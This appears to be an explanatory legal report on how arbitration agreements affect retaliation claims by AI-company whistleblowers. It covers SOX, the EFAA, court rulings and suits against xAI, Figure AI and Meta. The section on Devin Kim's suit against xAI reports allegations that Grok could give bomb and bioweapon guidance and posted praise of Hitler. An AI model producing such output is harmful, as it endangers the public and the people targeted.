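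Before going to court, she must complain to the US Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, and she hasn't caused the delay, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

SOX protects reports about mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, and about breaches of SEC rules or of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee has to report to a federal agency, Congress, or someone at the company with authority over her or the problem. The list does not include warnings about a model's behaviour, like the one Devin Kim says he gave at xAI.

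Whether SOX protects an employee can depend on how she words her report. If a researcher at a listed company writes to her manager, "This model is not safe to release," she has reported a danger, but SOX probably doesn't protect her. If she writes, "We told investors that this model passed its cyber evaluation, and it failed," she has plausibly reported securities fraud. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example could truthfully write the second email if the company had misled its investors. But engineers write emails to get a problem fixed, seldom with a lawsuit in mind, so many who had grounds for the second email will have sent the first.

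Courts have also read the bar on arbitration narrowly, exempting the SOX claim but leaving the rest of the arbitration agreement in force. A worker who sues over one dismissal under both SOX and section 1102.5 may have to present the same evidence to both a jury and an arbitrator. Some would drop one claim to avoid the expense.

Dodd-Frank also created its own retaliation claim, which looks better for workers in several ways. The employer doesn't have to be a public company, and the worker can sue without going to the Department of Labor and can recover double her lost pay. The claim would suit a researcher at a private laboratory who believes her employer misled investors in its last funding round. However, she must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that an internal report is not enough.

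Yet she would probably have to arbitrate. Boris Khazin told his supervisor at the brokerage TD Ameritrade that the pricing of one of its products broke securities rules, and he sued under Dodd-Frank after the company fired him. In *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent him to arbitration. The judges observed that Congress had banned arbitration in other whistleblower provisions of the same 2010 law but not in this one. The federal appeals court in New York agreed in *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019). The reasoning follows the text closely, but the result is odd. An employee who takes her evidence to the regulator loses the right to a jury on her Dodd-Frank claim, while a colleague who told only her boss can keep that right under SOX.

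### When SpaceX and Anthropic come under SOX

The SOX whistleblower section covers companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC, as they must to list shares on a US stock exchange, and companies that must file regular reports because they have sold securities to the public. SpaceX became covered when its registration took effect for its June 2026 listing. The section also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's consolidated accounts, so xAI's staff probably gained the protection the same day.

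SpaceX's listing does not create SOX claims for earlier retaliation. If SpaceX fired an engineer in March 2026 for reporting fraud, she has no SOX claim as a SpaceX employee, and the company can require her to arbitrate most other claims. An engineer who reported fraud in March and was fired in August is in a better position, because SpaceX was a covered company when it fired her. SpaceX could reply that SOX did not protect her report when she made it. The wording favours the engineer, since the section restricts what a covered company may do and sets no condition on when the company became one.

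Anthropic filed its registration statement in October 2026, but its staff gain SOX whistleblower protection only when the SEC declares the statement effective, usually just before the shares start trading, because that is when the company's duty to file regular reports begins. SOX elsewhere defines an "issuer" to include a company whose registration statement is still pending, but the whistleblower section doesn't use that term. OpenAI's agreement already excludes SOX claims from arbitration, but the exclusion is of little use to employees until the company has to file regular reports too.

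There is one exception to this for people at private companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that SOX also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The workers in that case helped run mutual funds that had no employees of their own. Trial courts have tended to limit the ruling to that sort of contract work, so SOX probably doesn't protect employees of an AI laboratory that only sells software to public companies.

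### How a harassment claim keeps a whole case in court

The EFAA gives workers a broader exemption from arbitration than SOX does. A person who alleges sexual harassment or assault can choose to make her pre-dispute arbitration agreement unenforceable "with respect to a case" that "relates to" the dispute. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, interpreted those words twice in 2026.

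Its November ruling, *Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX*, concerned eight engineers who circulated an open letter to SpaceX's management. The letter called Elon Musk a "distraction and embarrassment" and urged executives to disavow his sexually charged social media comments, according to Brittain (2026), in *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*. SpaceX fired four of them the next day for "conceiving, writing, and distributing" the letter. The human resources department then spent several weeks looking for others who had helped, according to Santiago (2026), in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*. Four more admitted it and were also fired.

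The engineers sued in 2024 for harassment, discrimination and retaliatory dismissal. SpaceX denied the allegations and moved to compel arbitration under the contracts all eight had signed. It argued that the EFAA applies only if a worker "adequately" alleges harassment, meaning in enough detail to survive an early motion to dismiss. It also said Musk's posts were not serious enough to have changed anyone's working conditions (Employment Practices Solutions, *Ninth Circuit Evaluates EFAA Pleading Requirements*, 2026).

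On 10 November the court ruled against SpaceX by two votes to one. The majority held that to "allege" something is to assert that it is true, whether or not it later proves to be. Congress had written stricter tests into other laws and chose not to here. The majority also held that a dispute over punishment for opposing alleged sexual harassment is itself part of a sexual harassment dispute. All eight employees said they lost their jobs for alleging sexual harassment, so the entire case stays in court.

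The dissenting judge would have asked whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to harassment under the relevant law. Otherwise, the judge warned, any worker could escape arbitration by calling her dispute harassment. The worry is reasonable, because companies bargain for arbitration partly to avoid fights over where a case belongs. But a lawyer who files a baseless allegation in federal court risks sanctions, and a trial judge can still dismiss a weak harassment claim later. The eight engineers may not have needed the lenient test anyway, because the trial judge had already found that they plausibly alleged a claim related to sexual harassment, according to *Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX* (2026), the American Association for Justice's summary of a brief supporting them.

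The August ruling involved a drug company, Structure Therapeutics. Ding Ding became its chief financial officer in December 2021, under an offer that required "final, binding and confidential arbitration". The company fired her the following March. She filed for arbitration, alleging discrimination based on her national origin and her status as a victim of domestic violence, and the two sides spent a year attending hearings and exchanging evidence.

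That evidence changed her view of what had happened. It included an email in which the chief executive described his "ideal phenotype" for her job and gave two men as examples. She also learned that the board had wanted a woman for diversity, and that the chief executive had relied on male bankers' complaints that she lectured them. She left the arbitration, citing the company's late payment of fees, and sued for sex discrimination and harassment.

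In *Ding v. Structure Therapeutics, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let Ding stay in court, also by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that she could not have chosen between court and arbitration for a harassment claim she did not yet know she had. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she thought the statute allows one choice and Ding had made it. She pointed out that an employer that litigates in court for a year loses its right to arbitrate, and she saw no reason to treat a worker differently.

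Under the limit the majority set, a worker who knows the facts behind her harassment claim and deliberately holds it back, or takes it to arbitration, may lose the right to go to court. That answers a good part of Rawlinson's objection, although judges must still work out what a worker understood and when. The same opinion held that harassment under California law need not involve sexual conduct. Persistently belittling a woman because she is a woman can be enough, so the exception is considerably wider than its name suggests.

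It also explained that related claims can go to court because Congress wrote "case" rather than "claim", so Ding could bring everything to court, including the domestic violence claim. Most courts read the word this way and would keep even a wage claim in court if the worker files it in the same suit, according to OnLabor, a labour-law blog. Under SOX, by contrast, only the whistleblower claim is exempt from arbitration.

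If a safety researcher's manager harassed her and then fired her after she complained about both the harassment and a dangerous model, her safety claim could stay in court with her other claims. That is less certain if the two complaints were unrelated. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) summarises a January 2026 case in which a federal trial judge kept a SpaceX security manager's claims in court, partly because her harassment claims were "intertwined" with the others. SpaceX appealed, and NWLC's *Shumway v. SpaceX, et al* (2026) describes a June brief urging the Ninth Circuit to let the ruling stand.

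A worker may still have to arbitrate if the dispute arose too early. The EFAA covers disputes and claims that arose on or after 3 March 2022, and Ding lost her job 19 days after that date. Combs, a former Netflix employee, said she was harassed between 2017 and 2021 and lost her job in December 2021 for complaining. She argued that her dispute arose only in August 2023, when she filed a complaint with a state agency. CPR's *EFAA Updates from the 9th, 6th & 2nd Circuits* reports that the Ninth Circuit unanimously disagreed in July 2026 and sent her to arbitration.

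The effect on what the public learns can be large. Ding's contract made her arbitration confidential, and the "phenotype" email first came out during a private exchange of evidence, but a published court opinion now describes it. A researcher fired purely for a safety warning, with no harassment involved, has no comparable way to get out of arbitration and into court.

### What government agencies can still do

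In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that an employee's arbitration agreement does not bind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which never signed it. Waffle House had fired Eric Baker, a grill operator in South Carolina, after he had a seizure about two weeks into the job. He had signed an arbitration agreement with his application, but he complained to the EEOC, and the agency sued the company. The Court allowed the agency to seek back pay and damages for Baker personally. The dissenters objected that this gave him, through the government, what he had promised not to seek in court.

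The principle also applies outside discrimination cases. An arbitration clause can't stop the SEC from investigating securities fraud or the Department of Labor from ruling on a SOX complaint. In 2023 a California appeals court applied similar reasoning when it let the state's Attorney General and Labor Commissioner sue Uber and Lyft, even though the companies' drivers had agreed to arbitrate. California's Attorney General can also seek penalties of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates SB 53's transparency duties.

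Workers can report to these agencies before they face any retaliation. The SEC pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties, and Bullock and Arnold put total rewards at more than $2.2 billion since 2012. The government pays the reward, so an arbitration clause does not affect it. An SEC rule also forbids companies to obstruct people who want to contact the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

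Agencies choose which complaints to act on, and most complaints never become lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission receives tens of thousands of charges a year and files perhaps one or two hundred cases. Agencies also keep many investigations confidential, so a report may lead to a change at the company without the public hearing of it.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) accused SpaceX of unlawfully firing engineers, but on 9 February 2026 it dismissed its own complaint for lack of jurisdiction, according to Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*. A month earlier, another federal agency, the National Mediation Board, had concluded that SpaceX falls under the law governing labour relations at railways and airlines, as the National Law Review explains. If the Ninth Circuit had then sent the engineers' own lawsuit to arbitration, they would have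 had no public hearing on why SpaceX fired them.

### Challenging the agreement itself

A worker whose claim fits none of these exceptions can still argue that her arbitration agreement is invalid. In California she would start with *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). Marybeth Armendariz and a colleague lost their jobs at a health company and sued for harassment and discrimination. Their arbitration agreements required employees, but not the company, to arbitrate claims of wrongful termination, and limited what an employee could recover. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreements.

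To show that an agreement is unconscionable under *Armendariz*, a worker must prove some procedural and some substantive unfairness. The procedural element concerns how the company obtained her agreement, and a form she must accept to get the job is usually modestly unfair in this sense. The substantive element concerns how one-sided the terms are. The more oppressive the process, the less one-sided the terms need to be, and vice versa.

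The court also set minimum standards for arbitrating rights a worker cannot sign away. The arbitrator must be neutral, must be able to award any remedy a court could, and must give a written decision. The worker must get adequate access to evidence, and the employer must pay any costs the worker would not have faced in court.

OpenAI seems to have drafted its applicant agreement with these standards in mind, and on paper the agreement meets nearly all of them. The most doubtful term limits fact-witness depositions to three, though the arbitrator can allow more. The California Supreme Court accepted a comparable arrangement in *Ramirez v. Charter Communications* (2024), where the contract allowed four. The release that OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024 would have been much easier to challenge because of its terms on costs and legal fees.

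A delegation clause can keep a judge from considering any of this. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker must challenge the delegation clause specifically. She would have to show, for example, that it is unfair to make her pay an arbitrator to rule on the contract's validity. That is hard to show when the company pays the arbitrator.

Workers have sometimes avoided arbitration by relying on another term in the contract. Many agreements contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if one term is invalid. If the clause refers to a court striking out terms, a worker can argue that the contract is unclear about whether a court or an arbitrator decides if a term is valid. Mealey's *9th Circuit Reverses Arbitration Denial In Fired Worker’s Discrimination Case* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument based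 on such a clause in a fired medical software salesperson's case, holding that the delegation clause in her agreement "clearly and unmistakably" gave that question to the arbitrator.

Critics see a conflict of interest here, because an arbitrator who finds the agreement invalid loses the fees for the rest of the case. Arbitrators apply the same state contract law as judges and sometimes rule against the clause, but if one misapplies *Armendariz*, the worker has almost no way to appeal. Congress avoided the problem in the EFAA, which requires a court to decide whether the Act applies even if the contract gives that question to an arbitrator. For that reason, the SpaceX security manager stayed in court despite a delegation clause.

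Judges also generally decide whether the worker ever agreed to the contract. The Ninth Circuit held that the medical supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific could not bind a former employee to arbitration terms just by emailing the terms, according to Law360's *Unread Arbitration Emails Are Unenforceable, 9th Circ. Rules*. An OpenAI applicant would find it harder to argue that she never agreed, because she has to submit an application. The outcome would depend largely on how clear the application form made it that she was agreeing to arbitrate.

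## What has happened when AI workers sued over retaliation?

An arbitration clause does not affect a lawsuit until the employer files a motion to compel arbitration. The two sides then argue over harassment claims, delegation clauses and unfair terms, and these arguments can last for years.

### What a motion to compel costs in time

Employers usually file a motion to compel arbitration early, often before they answer the complaint. In a wage case in Santa Barbara Superior Court, for example, a vineyard filed its motion on 23 December 2025, before answering. An employer that waits too long can lose the right to arbitrate. In *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company can give up that right by litigating in court, even if the delay did not harm the worker.

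A delegation clause sends most objections to the arbitrator, but judges sometimes decide them instead. Proskauer's *Avery v. TEKsystems, Inc., 165 F.4th 1219 (9th Cir. 2026)* (2026) describes a case in which the Ninth Circuit let a trial judge decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration, despite such a clause, because the workers had challenged the entire agreement. The case was unusual because TEKsystems, a staffing company, had sent out its agreement during a class action, along with messages calling class actions "wasteful".

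This stage alone can take months. In a whistleblower suit against Live Nation, the concert promoter, about five months passed between the company's request for arbitration and the judge's order. If the employer wins the motion, the worker then starts arbitration from the beginning. Under a contract like OpenAI's, she might wait another 80 days for an arbitrator.

The lawsuit stops at that point but stays open. In *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024), a case about delivery drivers in Arizona, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a federal judge must pause such a suit if either side asks, and may not dismiss it. If the arbitration collapses, for instance because the employer doesn't pay the fees, the worker can return to the same case without worrying that her deadline to sue has passed. But she generally can't appeal a pause right away, as she could a dismissal, so if the judge wrongly sent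 her to arbitration, she has to finish it before an appeals court will consider the mistake.

An employer that loses a motion to compel arbitration can appeal immediately. In *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), a customer's suit against a cryptocurrency exchange, the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the trial judge must pause the case until the company's appeal is over. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a company entitled to arbitrate would lose much of the benefit if it had to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, in the meantime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, would have let the trial judge weigh how a delay would harm each side. A delay can badly hurt a fired researcher, who has lost her salary and whose witnesses may change jobs or forget what they heard.

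California has tried to shorten the wait in its own courts. Under SB 365, a state law in force since January 2024, an employer's appeal no longer pauses the case automatically.

| Judge's ruling on the motion | In federal court | In California state court |
|---|---|---|
| The worker must arbitrate | The lawsuit pauses, and she generally can't appeal until the arbitration ends | Much the same, though she can ask for a special early review that appeals courts seldom grant |
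| The worker can stay in court | The employer can appeal at once, and the lawsuit stops until the appeal ends | The employer can appeal at once, but the lawsuit continues unless the judge pauses it |

Employers can argue that the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) overrides SB 365. Most other appeals in California pause the matter under appeal, so the state has arguably singled out arbitration for worse treatment. Supporters can reply that *Coinbase* interpreted a rule for federal courts, and that states may generally set procedure in their own courts.

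The case of the engineers whom SpaceX fired over their open letter went through the federal courts and moved more slowly. The cover of a brief by Public Justice, a legal advocacy group that supported the engineers, lists a 2024 case number in the trial court and a 2025 number in the appeals court. SpaceX's appeal ended in November 2026, so it took at least ten months. The engineers won the appeal, but after two years they have established only that a court will hear their claims.

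Workers can also win in the trial court and lose on appeal. *California Court Of Appeal Severs Overbroad And One-Sided Terms*, by Anderson, Bjork and Maatman of Duane Morris, a firm that represents employers, describes an October 2026 ruling against an employee of CN Motor Company. The trial judge had refused to compel arbitration, partly because of the employee's limited English and the time pressure he said he was under. The appeals court found only a low degree of unfairness in how the company obtained his agreement, and it removed the one-sided terms instead of throwing out the whole contract. A fair practical objection to SB 365 is that when a lawsuit continues during an appeal that ends this way, the two sides may have wasted a good deal of work.

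### Devin Kim's case against xAI

Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a state court in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026. His complaint, *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026), gives an unusually detailed account of a safety dispute inside an AI company. The account is his alone, and no court has tested it.

Kim had worked at Amazon and then at Scale AI, where he led a project that produced data to help OpenAI's systems detect harmful content. Before he joined xAI, he asked to speak to co-founder Guodong Zhang and safety adviser Dan Hendrycks about how the company handled risk. He started in April 2024, when xAI had about 30 employees, and says he lived in the office for the first four months. He built a platform that thousands of workers later used to collect training data. In December 2024, xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to another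 co-founder, Jimmy Ba.

Kim says he started complaining that month about how little support safety work had, after xAI released an image generator. In January 2025 he warned Hendrycks and Ba that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening tests of biological risk and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. According to Kim, Ba responded to warnings like these by saying "AI safety is useless", and had earlier said that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that European rules required, and that Elon Musk had to intervene.

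Kim was also concerned about discrimination. From June 2025 he and Hendrycks studied how Grok treated different racial groups, and Kim says he told Ba directly that the model was biased. On 8 July Grok produced posts on X praising Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code. Kim attributes the episode to clumsy instructions meant to overcome a possible bias in the model. Kim then moved to the safety team full-time, sent xAI's legal department a written report on discrimination in August, and later presented his findings to Musk.

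On Friday 12 September Kim gave Musk an update on the project. He and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for the following week. On Monday evening, according to Kim, Ba took him to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that the dismissal had no basis. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his explanation. That night Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back, and he says Musk never replied.

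The timing helps Kim, and so does the claim about changing explanations, because courts often treat shifting reasons as a sign that an employer is hiding the real one. But a supervisor who thought a project was going badly might also want to end it before a presentation. Much may depend on Hendrycks, and his ties to Kim would give xAI's lawyers an obvious reason to question his credibility. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had named Kim its president the week before he sued, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Musk could also be an important witness, because Kim says Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions.

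Kim brings five claims, all under California law:

- retaliation under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law
- retaliation under section 98.6 of the same code, which also protects that kind of report
- wrongful discharge in violation of public policy
- unfair competition
- breach of the duty of good faith that California law reads into his employment agreement

In his last claim, Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, though he doesn't say how much he lost. He also wants lost pay, damages for emotional distress, punitive damages and a jury trial.

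Section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, so Kim's lawyers had to connect his warnings to specific laws. They link the warnings about weapons to a federal ban on giving out bomb-making information in certain circumstances, and his bias findings to a California policy against discrimination in AI systems. They also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. xAI could answer that Kim was warning about what a product might do, and that nobody at the company knew of a user planning violence. But the law requires only that Kim had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking the law.

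If Kim signed an ordinary arbitration agreement, xAI could ask to arbitrate all five claims. He alleges no sexual harassment, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) probably didn't cover him, because xAI was a private company when it fired him. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect more than three months later.

It is not publicly known whether Kim signed an arbitration agreement. He refers to an employment agreement and does not mention arbitration, but his lawyers had no reason to mention it because arbitration is a defence for the company to raise. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no published report describes an answer to the lawsuit or a motion to compel arbitration from either company. The court's case file would show whether they have filed either.

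SpaceX's record suggests that the companies would use a clause if they had one. Besides the case of the eight engineers, SpaceX pressed for arbitration of a harassment suit in a California state court (Clough, 2024, *SpaceX Urges Arbitration Of Sex Harassment Suit*). A state appeals court upheld a refusal to send a former employee's case to arbitration (Elletson, 2025, *Appeals Court Won't Kick SpaceX Sex Bias Suit To Arbitration*). She alleged that her boss had forced her into a sexual relationship.

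Kim's choice of state court could matter if xAI files a motion to compel arbitration. Federal courts hear state-law claims mainly when the two sides come from different states. Kim lived in California and xAI has its headquarters there, so xAI would struggle to move the case to federal court. If a state judge denied the motion and xAI appealed, SB 365 would let Kim's lawyers keep gathering evidence during the appeal, unless the judge ordered a pause.

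### The suits against Figure AI and Meta

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a humanoid robot startup. He sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, claiming it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says he warned them that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*.

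Figure had asked Gruendel to present a safety plan to two potential investors, who later funded the company. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, he also alleges that Figure drastically changed the plan in the same month the funding round closed, and that this "could be interpreted as fraud". A warning like that might support a SOX claim at a listed company, but Figure is private. Gruendel would probably have to rely on California law, which doesn't protect his claim from arbitration.

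Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Gruendel says the company told him it was because of a vague "change in business direction". If he can prove that, Figure will have to explain why the two reasons differ. He is seeking punitive damages and a jury trial. No published report mentions a request by Figure for arbitration or any later ruling. If Figure did ask for arbitration and lost, the *Coinbase* rule would halt the case while Figure appealed, because Gruendel sued in federal court.

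The case against Meta began two months earlier and has progressed further. Meta develops AI models, and although the case isn't about one, a security researcher at any large AI company might bring a similar claim. Attaullah Baig became head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* reports his allegations that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, and that security failures let attackers take over 100,000 users' accounts a day. He wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in January 2024, and later told him that he had gone to federal securities regulators. Baig says Meta fired him soon afterwards.

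Attaullah Baig sued Meta, Zuckerberg and four other people under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in *Attaullah Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta could not have forced that claim into arbitration under a clause signed at hiring, and the published accounts of the case mention only motions to dismiss. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claim in March 2026 but allowed Baig to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had not alleged enough facts to show that he reported securities fraud, wire fraud or a breach of the rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems. The judge also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

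Baig has since rewritten his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has asked the judge to permanently dismiss the fourth version. Meta argues that this version repeats theories the judge has already rejected, and that Baig still hasn't shown that the managers responsible knew about the reports SOX protects.

### A whistleblower suit that went to arbitration

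No court appears to have published a ruling that sent an AI worker's retaliation claim over a safety warning to arbitration. The suit against Live Nation gives some idea of how such a case might go.

Nicholas Rumanes, a former Live Nation vice president, sued the company for $35 million in a California state court in April 2026. *'Serious Misconduct' At Live Nation, Ex-VP Says In $35M Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reports his claim that Live Nation fired him for exposing misconduct, including inflating project revenues to win deals and hiding "junk fees" on tickets. Live Nation replied that he had mistaken forward-looking estimates for statements of fact, and called the $35 million "plainly an attention-getting figure".

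In June, Live Nation asked for arbitration. According to Complete Music Update's *Live Nation wants to push embarrassing legal spat with former employee* (2026), the company's evidence came from an HR director and the records of its software for new hires. The company had put an arbitration agreement in Rumanes's account on 23 April 2022, and he signed it electronically three days later, at 2:12:45 pm. An employee can hardly deny having signed when there are records like that. AI companies that have new staff sign online presumably have similar ones.

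In November 2026 the judge ruled that Rumanes must arbitrate. But he was concerned about the arbitrator's rules on discovery and told both sides they could bring disputes over evidence back to him, according to Law360's *Live Nation Ex-VP Must Arbitrate $35M Whistleblower Suit*. Normally the arbitrator would settle those disputes. The arrangement could help Rumanes if Live Nation holds back documents, and it may bring some arguments over evidence into open court.

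Rumanes might have kept part of his case in court. Live Nation is a public company, and inflated financial figures are the kind of misconduct SOX covers. But he sued about 11 months after his dismissal in May 2025, well past the 180-day deadline for a SOX complaint to the Department of Labor. The published accounts don't say whether he had complained to the department in time. An AI worker at a listed company who first sees a lawyer in the seventh month after her dismissal could lose her protection from arbitration the same way.

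Even so, suing first made Rumanes's allegations and Live Nation's answer public, which a private demand would not have done. Both remain public despite the order to arbitrate. Live Nation says he wanted attention. Some workers with arbitration clauses probably do sue for that reason, expecting the court to order arbitration.

### Why the public cases are a poor sample

Most lawyers whose client is bound by an arbitration clause have good reasons not to sue in court. Litigating the employer's motion to compel arbitration takes months and adds legal fees, and the publicity may anger an employer who would otherwise have settled. Many lawyers will instead file a private arbitration demand or negotiate without filing anything. The suits that reach the news therefore come mostly from workers who had no clause, had a claim exempt from it, or have not yet faced a motion to compel. *Chatterjee v.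 Google*, a machine-learning researcher's retaliation suit, is public partly because Google had stopped requiring arbitration.

Public lawsuits don't show how many AI workers bring retaliation claims in private arbitration. If ten workers sued in a given year, five others could have filed private demands, or 500 could have. The public cases also can't show how often employers win motions to compel arbitration, because workers with the weakest arguments against arbitration are the least likely to go to court.

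The number of hidden cases could also be small. Few people who lose a job bring a legal claim, and many disputes end in a severance agreement before anyone files one, whether or not the company has an arbitration clause. The three AI-company suits here don't show whether the number is large or small. To find out, researchers would need a count of the arbitration demands workers have filed against AI companies, and the outcomes.

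## How much of an arbitration stays hidden from the public, and should it?

Mary Inman, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told the news site Rest of World in 2026 that arbitrated disputes "never see the light of day". Some have reached the newspapers, so this isn't literally true, but a few famous exceptions don't refute her general point, because nobody can count the disputes that stayed hidden. It is more useful to ask how much an outsider could learn about an ordinary case, in which neither side seeks publicity.

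### Where the secrecy comes from

Most of the secrecy comes from taking a dispute to an arbitrator, who doesn't keep a public file as a court does. On the day Attaullah Baig sued Meta, PacerMonitor (2025), a service that tracks court cases, listed the case number, the judge, all six defendants, Baig's lawyers and the court's first scheduling order. If he had sent the same allegations to an arbitration provider, a reporter would have had nothing to look up. Reporters can also walk into a courtroom, while an arbitrator can keep outsiders out of a hearing.

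At OpenAI, secrecy would mostly come from the lack of a public case file, because the company's applicant agreement doesn't make the arbitration confidential. A fired safety researcher could tell a journalist that she had filed a claim and what she alleged, but the journalist would have no file to check her account against. Her separate confidentiality agreement might still forbid her to describe the model.

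The arbitration providers' rules add only limited confidentiality. JAMS's employment rules require JAMS and the arbitrator to keep the proceeding and the award confidential, except where a court case over the award makes disclosure necessary, but they put no general duty of silence on the worker or the employer. The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) 2009 employment rules likewise place the duty on the arbitrator. Under either set of rules, though, the arbitrator can issue orders that bind both sides, for example to protect trade secrets.

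The AAA's 2009 rules also make awards available to the public for a fee, without the names of the parties and witnesses unless a party agrees to be named. A lawyer could learn how an arbitrator reasoned about a whistleblower claim, but usually not which company lost.

A contract can require more secrecy than the arbitration providers do. SpaceX's employees agree to "confidential" arbitration, as did Ding Ding at the drug company Structure Therapeutics. Such a term applies to the worker as well as the arbitrator, and the employer can claim damages if she breaks it. Lawyers can argue about whether "confidential" covers only what happens at the hearing or also the fact that a dispute exists. A worker who can't afford to risk damages will probably say nothing about the dispute.

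Settlements are private in both court and arbitration. The employer pays, the worker drops the claim, and both usually promise to keep the terms secret. If the worker sued, the court still has her complaint on file, but in arbitration the only written record of her allegations may be a demand held by the employer and the arbitration provider.

### How facts still get out

A count of workers' arbitration demands against AI companies would show how many disputes are hidden, and California requires arbitration companies to publish records that come close to such a count. Section 1281.96 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure applies to companies that run consumer arbitrations, a category that includes most employment cases. They must publish a table of their cases from the past five years, listing for each the employer's name, the worker's salary range, the amount claimed, the dates, the arbitrator,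 the fees, how the case ended and who won. They must also name the worker's lawyer, if there was one, but not the worker.

A fired safety researcher's case might appear in the table as a $2 million claim against OpenAI by an employee paid more than $250,000, settled after seven months. The table has no column for what the researcher alleged, so a reporter who found the entry could not tell from it whether the case concerned a dangerous model or an unpaid bonus, though the reporter could call the lawyer and ask.

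Some disputes would never appear in the providers' tables. If a worker and OpenAI settle during the 30-day cooling-off period, no provider has a case to report. JAMS takes over only if the two sides can't agree on an arbitrator, so a case heard by a retired judge who works alone may also be missing. Researchers have still studied who wins using these tables, which are the only regular public record of employment arbitration.

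More detail comes out when someone asks a court to confirm or overturn an award. Cristina Balan, a former Tesla engineer, sued the company for defamation in January 2019, and Tesla moved to compel arbitration that April. According to Proskauer, Tesla and Elon Musk won the arbitration because California's one-year deadline had passed. Tesla itself put the outcome on a public docket when it filed its *Petition to Confirm Arbitration Award* (2021) in a federal court.

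Workers who lose in arbitration sometimes do the same. David McNeill asked a federal court in Washington to overturn an arbitrator's decision that he had brought his age discrimination claim against IBM too late. In an opinion that anyone can read, *McNeil v. International Business Machines Corp*, Judge Cobb (2023) found no grounds to do so under an "exceptionally deferential" standard.

When the worker wins, an employer can often keep the award out of public view by paying it. In *Stafford v. IBM* (2023), a former IBM employee won an age discrimination award and asked a court to confirm it and make it public. IBM paid in full. The federal appeals court in New York held that the payment left nothing to confirm, and it kept the award sealed. Awards in court files are therefore more likely to be ones the worker lost or the employer refused to pay, which makes them a poor guide to how arbitrations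 usually end.

Federal courts can hear such a petition only if it has its own ground for federal jurisdiction. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Tesla's award against Balan did not supply one because it was for zero dollars. A worker can avoid this problem by suing in federal court before she goes to arbitration. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a court that has paused a lawsuit for arbitration keeps the power to confirm or overturn the award, as the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026) explain. The award can then be filed on the public docket of her lawsuit.

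Suing first also puts the allegations on record before any order to arbitrate, as in the Live Nation case. In 2025, a New York federal judge ordered a former Meta employee to arbitrate a claim that the company had retaliated over complaints about its treatment of women, according to Mealey's *Meta's Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act 'Retaliation' Suit* (2025). Workers can also ask a court for urgent help. After Meta announced about 8,000 layoffs in April 2026, 26 current and former employees sought a temporary order, alleging that the company had used AI to choose whom to dismiss. The judge refused but left open the possibility of an injunction once there was evidence about Meta's criteria and systems, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

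Agency complaints are less visible. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not publish tips, but Department of Labor judges generally hold public hearings on Sarbanes-Oxley Act complaints and publish their decisions.

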